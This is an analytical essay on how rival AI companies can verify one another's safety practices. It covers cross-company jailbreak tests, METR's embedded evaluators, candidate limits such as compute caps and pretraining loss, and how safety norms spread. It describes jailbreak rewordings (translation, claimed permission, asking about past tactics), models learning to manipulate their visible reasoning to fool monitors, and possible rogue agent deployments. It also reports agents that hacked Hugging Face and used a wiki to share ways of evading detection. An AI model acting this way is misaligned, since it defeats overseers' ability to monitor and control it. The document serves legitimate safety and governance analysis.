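The jailbreak test shows how easily a company could misjudge a rival. OpenAI asked the models 60 questions that its policies prohibit, each in about 20 variations, for example by translating it, adding distracting instructions or telling the model that it had permission to answer. An automated grader scored the replies. Both Claude models refused to explain the most effective tactics for promoting racism, but answered when asked which tactics had worked in the past. o3 and o4-mini refused both versions, but asking about the past did get o4-mini to explain in detail how a dirty restaurant could fool a health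 inspector.

On the automated scores, the Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by the grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide his dislike of babies, old people and people with disabilities from prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing flatly but failed Opus 4 for giving him a list of lawful criteria for choosing tenants. It made mistakes like this about every model, but more often about Claude. If OpenAI had published only the scores, it would have made a competitor look less safe than it was.

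Other errors could make Claude look better than it was. The Claude models sometimes resisted requests translated into Guaraní, a South American language, but apparently because they didn't understand them. Claude's lead in following instructions was partly to be expected, because OpenAI had built that test by having people attack particular models, mainly its own, and then replayed the same prompts to Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that those prompts weren't designed to find.

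OpenAI learned things about Claude that would have been hard to establish with the outer safeguards in place. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, usually makes models safer, but Claude sometimes did worse with it. This happened in one of the jailbreak tests and, for Opus 4, in the scheming tests. In another test, where the model had to tutor a student in math without giving the answer, Sonnet 4 without reasoning outperformed Opus 4 with reasoning.

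Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive with clearly harmful requests than it had expected, according to IBTimes UK. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks than general chat models.

OpenAI wrote that it had found similar results internally and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. It got more from Anthropic's tests in areas it did not usually cover, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". The exercise seems more useful as a source of new tests than as a way to catch a rival breaking a norm. Both companies had volunteered, and each knew which models the other would examine. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, since neither company knew the other's models as well as its own. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so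 Anthropic's findings covered its previous generation of models.

### Private sharing between companies

Companies also tell each other things they don't publish. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one member discovers a new jailbreak that also works on another's model, or notices a group of attackers moving between services, it can warn the other long before either publishes anything.

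An information-sharing agreement like this works best against threats that all members face. A company that finds an attack gains from warning the others because it will want their warnings later, but it gains nothing by reporting that it skipped one of its own tests. Outsiders can't see what members share, and the agreement doesn't cover companies outside the forum, including the Chinese developers.

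In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Few details are public, so it is unclear whether any of the three companies can now see the others' unreleased models or test results. Their other competitors may not have known about the work during those weeks.

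The comparison with aviation is only partly encouraging, because an AI company can have a serious failure that nobody outside the company notices. A plane crash is impossible to hide, and official investigators publish the causes, so airlines learn from one another's failures whether or not the airline involved wants them to.

Legal risk also discourages companies from being candid with each other. Kitson describes a bill in Congress that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. These threats come mainly from outside the companies, so the exemption as described would do little to protect a company that wanted to compare safeguards with a competitor.

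### Staff who move, and signs of computing capacity

People who move between AI companies know things that no test of a released model could show, such as how a company trains its models and whether managers listen when a safety result is bad. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Coxon wrote in a post that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence. Several Anthropic employees supported the post, including the safety lead Evan Hubinger.

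Few people can compare two frontier companies from the inside, so Coxon's view deserves some weight. But his warning was an overall judgment and did not identify a particular safeguard that either company had dropped, which a competitor would need to make a complaint. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law make such details risky for a former employee to share and for a new employer to use. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who resigns in protest may have seen the company at its worst, and someone who leaves for more money may have no reason to mention its safety record.

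Signs of computing capacity, by contrast, are the only early warning A gets. Data centers need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, so A may learn that B is expanding a year or more before B trains a model there. A can then roughly estimate the most B could train, but can't see how B divides its chips among training, experiments and serving customers. From outside, A couldn't tell whether B used two months of its whole capacity on one enormous model or on dozens of small experiments.

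Companies have better figures internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Companies could also report pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and would be a more direct sign of progress. One company could not learn anything about another's safeguards from these figures.

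### Embedded evaluators

An outsider working inside an AI company could see most of what its competitors can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They will check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

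Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan a "great idea" and said the company would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Anthropic said on October 15 that it had started giving employee-level access to a team from METR, was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The METR team has six researchers, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

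METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large publication from inside Anthropic, came out under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

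Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Even with nearly three months of inside access, METR could not estimate the figure precisely. It published a week after finishing the study, far more quickly than the risk reports.

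Competitors therefore get the evaluators' conclusions when everyone else does, and they don't get most of the evidence. Under METR's confidentiality rules, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, they refer to it by a codename, and even the developer's name is secret (METR, 2026). An evaluator who learned something worrying at B could not mention it informally to a friend at A.

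The chair of a House of Commons committee asked for METR's full report on AI research and development at Anthropic. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, though she accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He added that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

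Embedded evaluators could still help companies check one another despite this secrecy. Company A needs to know whether company B ran the tests it promised and kept its safeguards in place, which an evaluator could report in a sentence without revealing B's training data or helping anyone build a better model. But METR's November study was about speed, and from it Anthropic's competitors learned that the company was probably improving twice as fast as before. In some of the race models discussed earlier, such information about capability could lead a close competitor to cut corners.

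An evaluator that works with several companies could also compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the final report, but each could drop out silently at any point before approving the use of its information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected such choices, and that in some cases it had left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These concessions were reasonable for a first attempt, since a company that feared a bad ranking might have refused to take part, but they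 left the companies without a comparison that only METR was able to provide.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

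Comparing evaluators to bank supervisors does make the arrangement look stronger than it is, since a bank can't remove its supervisor. For self-policing, though, an evaluator's candor matters more than its authority, because company A mainly needs it to report truthfully on what it saw at company B. METR's record on candor is decent. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning and told readers how much evidence Anthropic removed. The concern about social ties is harder to dismiss. A has to trust an evaluator that B chose and can remove, and A might fairly wonder how hard that evaluator would push B.

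### What stays hidden

Without someone inside company B, company A knows very little about:

- models that B has trained but not released, including how capable they are and whether B has tested them;
- B's internal use of its models, such as how many AI agents it runs, what they can access and who monitors them;
- how B trains its models, including methods that might make them more dangerous or harder to control;
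- safeguards that leave no trace in the product, such as account monitoring and protection of the model's weights;
- incidents that B has dealt with quietly.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face on their own. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier case, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. Nolan reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share ways to evade restrictions and detection. The wiki was on the open internet, so outsiders could find the evidence. If the agents had done the same thing on OpenAI's own network, its competitors might never have heard of it.

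These gaps matter more because a model can be dangerous before customers get hold of it. AI companies now use their strongest models to write code and do research before releasing them, and often give them wide access to internal systems. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR judged that agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such a deployment hard to shut down, but it expected this to become substantially easier for them in the coming months.

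Internal use can also widen a company's lead. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If company B's best model helps build the next one, B benefits from it for as long as it stays in-house. Suppose B starts using a model internally in January with poor safeguards and releases it in June. Company A can't test it until June, when B may already be using its successor. If B never releases the model, A never gets to test it. Companies can therefore police a norm about releases fairly well from outside, but enforcing a norm about internal use depends almost entirely on evaluators, whistleblowers and luck.

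Competitors can only partly verify Anthropic's pause on releasing its next frontier model. Anyone can check that the model is not on sale, but until an evaluator reports, competitors have to take Anthropic's word about whether it has slowed its training or is using the unreleased model to speed up its research.

Competitors can learn little about each other's models from government testing. In a written answer of December 3, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a British minister stated that the country's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. Three months earlier, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The minister's general assurance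 could still be true, but a competitor could not tell from it which models the institute had tested.

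## What makes a limit that rival companies can share

Even if one company could see everything a rival did, the two would need a shared limit before the first could say that the rival had broken it. They can't settle on one by ordinary bargaining, because each keeps its plans secret, neither can force the other to keep a promise, and competition law makes some conversations between them risky. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people reach an understanding in conditions like these.

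### Lines that stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had agreed on neither and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to name the same side of a coin as an unseen partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Heads is no better than tails, but each person looked for the answer that the other would expect. Schelling called such answers focal points.

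Schelling thought adversaries find limits in the same way. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. He pointed out that a rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" was simple. An obvious limit also gives both sides a reason to keep to it, because once one side breaks it, there is no obvious next place to stop.

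AI companies might therefore find it easiest to settle on flat prohibitions and round numbers. But a limit can stand out for reasons unrelated to safety. People notice 10²⁶ because they count in tens, but nothing in particular happens to a model at that point.

### Four tests for a boundary norm

A shared line also has to hold up once companies have an incentive to cross it. That suggests four tests:

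- Rivals can tell when a company crosses the line. In the repeated game, restraint pays only if a breach comes to light quickly.
- The line means the same in every company. Otherwise A may punish B for something that B honestly thinks is acceptable.
- A company can't easily meet the norm in form only. B gains by racing, so it has a reason to look for conduct that fits the wording and defeats the purpose.
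- The line tracks the danger. Companies could keep to a clear, visible limit for years and be no safer for it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, arrive at similar requirements for a rule that would cap the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that slows progress, that companies can't escape by relabeling their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements and be as simple as "no gas", but it would also restrict safety research, so they accept a more complicated rule.

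### Four candidate limits

| Limit | Can rivals see a breach? | Same meaning everywhere? | Hard to meet in form only? | Tracks the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant help with biological weapons | Often, once the model is on sale | Partly | Partly | Closely, but only one danger |
| Capability threshold | Rarely before release | Not yet | No, because weak testing finds less | Closely, if the tests work |
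| Cap on training compute | Roughly | Yes | Partly | Loosely |
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | Not without an auditor | The days do, the rest doesn't | Partly | Loosely |

A ban on helping people make biological weapons comes closest to "no gas". Most people already regard these weapons as off limits, and a rival can test a released model. But a model that teaches biology will inevitably teach some things that a weapon-maker needs, so companies ban only *significant* help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already differ on how much help is significant and what to compare it with. The Frontier Model Forum describes a trial that could settle individual cases. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without the model, and researchers measure how much it raises their success rate. A company could still appear to satisfy the ban by training its model to refuse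 obvious questions but not reworded versions of them.

A capability threshold can cover other dangers as well, and companies choose it because it marks a danger. But the company usually finds out first whether its model has crossed the threshold, and a company that tests lazily will find less. A model might fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time, and a rival that reads the result can't tell which. Honest companies also have trouble measuring capabilities, and according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said in the autumn of 2026 it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically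 speeding up its research. That threshold applies only to Anthropic, so nobody could tell from the announcement whether OpenAI had reached the same point.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) such as single additions or multiplications. A FLOP is the same at every company, and large data centers are hard to hide. California's safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than this. He said that much recent progress had come from better algorithms and that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a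 threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic thinks it trains its models more efficiently.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored computing sites may soon be enough for dangerous models. A reader replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also gives compute a larger role, arguing that over several years AI improves as companies train it on larger computers and that algorithmic advances tend to come with access to compute. This may well be right, but a trend over several years is too imprecise a basis for a compute limit, which has to separate individual models into safe and dangerous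 ones.

A speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which then help build the next generation faster. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before they use it for AI research. Anthropic has started with 14 days, which Constantin reports is an experiment and may be extended. Everyone counts days the same way, but each company must also decide which models advance the frontier, when training has finished, and which work counts as research on future models, and its rivals can't see any of this.

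annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to make the wait checkable. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer couldn't swap in a newer model and claim that it had already served its time. The auditor would still need some way to see which model the staff were actually using.

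A wait may not slow progress much even if everyone obeys it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend heavily on the forecast, but this explanation seems sound. A fixed wait also lasts just as long whether the safety testers find nothing or find something alarming.

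### Pretraining loss and perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing limits on pretraining loss, a figure that companies had mostly kept private. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The company then trains the resulting base model further, largely by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well and teaches the model to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures only how well the base model predicts text.

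To calculate it, a company takes text that the model has never seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here are two made-up models on a text of three tokens:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first token | 50% | 50% |
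| Probability given to the second token | 25% | 50% |
| Probability given to the third token | 12.5% | 25% |
| Loss | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Model 1 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The figure for Model 2 is about two and a half. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can achieve that on ordinary text because human writing isn't fully predictable.

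GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI calculates loss in the usual way, described above, the typical probability its models gave to the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. A limit on loss would have to be precise, because models whose losses differ by only a few hundredths can be very different.

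### OpenAI's case for a shared limit

Pachocki had already written in *An Alien Mind*, in September 2026, that companies' separate safety frameworks should develop into widely mandated "safety bars" that a company must clear before it continues. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce them. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace in the meantime.

On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed a measurement for these standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. If he is right, better prediction is the progress most worth tracking. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, conceding that they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands.

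Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). They would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims. The first limit would hold until companies could monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

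The focus on monitoring follows from a problem Pachocki described in September. OpenAI mainly monitors a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the model for what it writes there, so that it doesn't learn to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and more of that reasoning now overlaps with communication that OpenAI has to supervise. Better pretraining has also made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. This last point is probably the best argument for a loss limit, though Pachocki doesn't present it as one, because as loss falls, a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down for a monitor to check.

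Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Their reason for the first principle is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Reece observes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how far ahead of people it gets.

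The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A limit that rises only after a company passes a hard test is still a limit, so Downes (2026) goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future* by calling this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But Downes would be right if each company could decide for itself when it was confident enough to raise its limits.

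OpenAI's figures also show that the placement of the first limit matters a great deal. They cover 13 models, all scored on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. OpenAI would have taken more than two years at the old rate to reach a limit set 0.05 below its best model's loss, but would take about four months at the new rate.

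*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is partly an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that the measures differ because some models use additional output better than others, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains the mismatch, companies won't know whether a falling loss means danger is growing at the same rate.

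### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's most capable internal model. Readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company tests its models on its own code.

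Kaplan grants that loss is an excellent research tool. It lets a company forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, before spending anything on reinforcement learning. Kaplan also says loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities. If a base model predicts text very well, the finished model will be at least fairly capable, so a very low loss is a useful warning.

But loss sets no upper bound, and this is the first of Kaplan's three objections to using it as a limit. He compares models by their loss and by their score on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale:

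| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The gap is smaller among Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a cap on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. That is a serious error for a safety limit, and it occurs between two models from the same company, OpenAI.

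Kaplan also objects that a company can shift the number by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. Finally, he objects that a cap would make companies put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Summarizing Anthropic's post, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train models. Progress might then jump once the cap rose.

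The argument about reinforcement learning is harder to settle than the one about the numbers. Pachocki's September essay partly supports a cap on pretraining, because when a model's ability depends on written reasoning, a monitor can read that reasoning. But it also warns that a model under enough pressure to achieve very hard goals can learn to bend its good intentions to fit them. If a company stopped improving its base models and made up the difference with much heavier reinforcement learning, it might end up with a model that has worse motives, even though its reasoning is still visible. Nobody seems to have tested whether the benefit of readable reasoning is larger than the harm to motives in frontier models.

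Kaplan still wants companies to coordinate and share loss figures. According to Faisal, he proposes three measures instead of a single cap: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures for models that outsiders can't access.

These measures track the danger more closely than loss does, but each would make a less clear limit. Companies can train models to do well on benchmarks. A test of evasion is only as reliable as its monitor, and METR's inside estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic had a wide margin of error. If the norm were that AI must not double the pace of research, METR could not have said with much confidence whether Anthropic had broken it.

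### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

Kaplan's comparison shows that models can improve while loss stays the same, but not how quickly they would improve under a cap. Ivanov, of the research group Aether, tried to estimate this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 30, 2026). Outsiders can measure an open-weight model's loss if the developer has also released the base model. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a simple equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

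With perplexity held constant, the effect of release date was an improvement of 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held for the leading companies under a cap, a gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months, or between 16 and 34 months across the interval.

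Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer so directly. His models come from a period when developers could improve pretraining and later training together. Under a cap, they would move staff and computing power into the methods still open to them, and progress at fixed perplexity would probably speed up. He therefore treats a halving as the most that a cap could achieve. The estimate may also be biased in the other direction. Open-weight developers may have caught up partly by copying the leading companies' techniques or training on their models' outputs, and the leaders would have nobody ahead of them to copy. A straight-line fit to only 19 models can't separate these effects.

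A loss limit could be useful even if Kaplan's criticism is right. Ivanov remarks that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and might be the right amount. The limit would not stop dangerous progress, but it might give companies more time for safety research.

### Judging the loss limit

Rivals can't see from outside whether the developer of a closed model has breached the limit. A company that sells access to a finished model doesn't usually let customers measure the base model behind it, and it may keep its newest base model to itself. Rivals would have to rely on the company's own figure or on an evaluator inside the company, who could at least run the test quickly, without biologists or a long trial. The limit would be easiest to check for open-weight developers, but they are mostly outside the current talks.

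The limit doesn't yet mean the same thing at every company, because a loss of 0.75 on OpenAI's code isn't equivalent to a loss of 0.75 on Anthropic's. It seems companies could fix this by using a common test. Ivanov adjusted for the models' different tokens and tested them on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and the choice of text barely changed his main result. Someone all the companies trusted would have to keep the test text secret and replace it regularly, because a model that had trained on it would get an artificially low loss.

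A company under a cap would instead want a loss that makes its model look worse than it is. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could be extremely capable. Subtler methods, such as leaving certain kinds of code out of pretraining and teaching them later, might be hard to catch. An evaluator would have a fair chance of noticing if they could see the training process, but not if they received only the final number.

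Loss partly tracks the danger, since it reflects real improvements in pretraining and may indicate how much a model can do without visible reasoning. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows that loss can't be the only measure, but Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree less than it seems. Both want several measurements, and Kaplan mainly objects to making loss the deciding one.

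OpenAI has left the hardest parts open. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. There is no obvious focal point while every company has its own scale. "No lower than today's best" is simple enough to stand out, but it would freeze the current ranking, so the companies that are behind would have little reason to accept it. The monitoring milestone needs an equally clear definition, because a company that wants to continue will be inclined to think its monitoring is good enough.

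OpenAI has also not named anyone to verify the figures. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays provides for outside checks, although Pachocki had mentioned third-party auditors in September. There is no stated consequence for a company that crosses the limit. If B's loss fell slightly below the agreed figure, A's simplest response would be to let its own loss fall too, and because the scale is smooth, nothing would mark the next place for either to stop.

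## How safety practices spread from one company to another

AI companies have not agreed on a loss limit, but the leading American ones have safety frameworks with much the same parts. The first companies to write these frameworks did so separately. Firms in many older industries have also become alike without agreeing to, and sociologists have a well-known explanation for this.

### Three pressures that make firms alike

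DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of a 1983 paper, describe a paradox in which organizations become more similar as their leaders try to change them. They attribute this to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others with power over a firm, such as a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who can't tell what works tend to copy a firm that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards in training and bring them to each employer.

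Company A might publish a safety framework because a law requires one, or because company B has one and A's managers have no better idea of what to do. It might also publish one because its safety staff, who belong to the same small professional circle as B's, think that every responsible lab should have one. The document could look the same in each case, but the reason for publishing it affects how long it lasts. If A was only copying B, it may drop a promise as soon as B does.

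In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the paper forty years later, Powell (2023) argues that competition alone makes firms in the same niche similar where it is fierce and rewards performance. The three pressures explain similarity elsewhere, for example where success is ambiguous. AI companies are in both situations. Customers can measure how well a model writes code, so competition makes the products more alike. Copying should be common among safety frameworks, since no customer can measure whether one would prevent a catastrophe.

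The theory that organizations in the same field grow alike has had a lot of attention but little direct testing. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, reviewed decades of research and found that most of it assumed this convergence. The studies that did check measured similarity in different ways and got different answers. In one, British public organizations had largely complied with pressure to change but had converged much less on a common practice.

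Boxenbaum and Jonsson also discuss decoupling, in which an organization adopts the structure that outsiders expect while its staff keep working as before. Decoupling lasts only while outsiders trust the organization to do what it claims, so managers have a reason to avoid close inspection. A published framework is therefore fairly weak evidence of what happens inside an AI company.

### Amodei's race to the top

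In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes a more hopeful way for practices to spread. A company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and "market-like forces" then lead its rivals to adopt it. His main example is recruiting, where he says many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some practice X. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done this, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers or the media.

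Amodei compares the spread of safety practices to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but the pressure on rivals comes at least partly from researchers who share professional standards, are scarce and can choose where to work. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, that a company does more to raise others' standards when it leads, and that leading accelerates the whole field.

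The recruiting story holds only if enough sought-after candidates care more about X than about pay, colleagues or computing power. They also have to be able to see X before they join. They can read a published framework, but they can hardly judge how thoroughly a company tests its internal models. The rejected company then has to hear the reason, believe it, and lose more by missing those recruits than it would by adopting X. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gained two points by racing while its rival held back, so the lost recruits would have to be worth more than two points. Finally, the company has to adopt X, not something less demanding that looks the same to job candidates.

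If the researchers who care most about safety keep choosing Anthropic, fewer will be left at other companies to argue for safety practices there.

Nobody seems to have tested the recruiting mechanism independently. Amodei is well placed to notice it, but he mostly hears from people who accepted his offers, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The closest evidence from outside AI is a study, described by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, of an elite financial firm that copied practices from prestigious firms and from firms where it had recruited executives. The study supports the general idea that hiring spreads practices, but those executives brought ideas to their new employer, while in Amodei's account the news goes to the employer that recruits turned down. If AI companies resemble that financial firm, Anthropic's practices may spread more through departing employees than through new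 ones.

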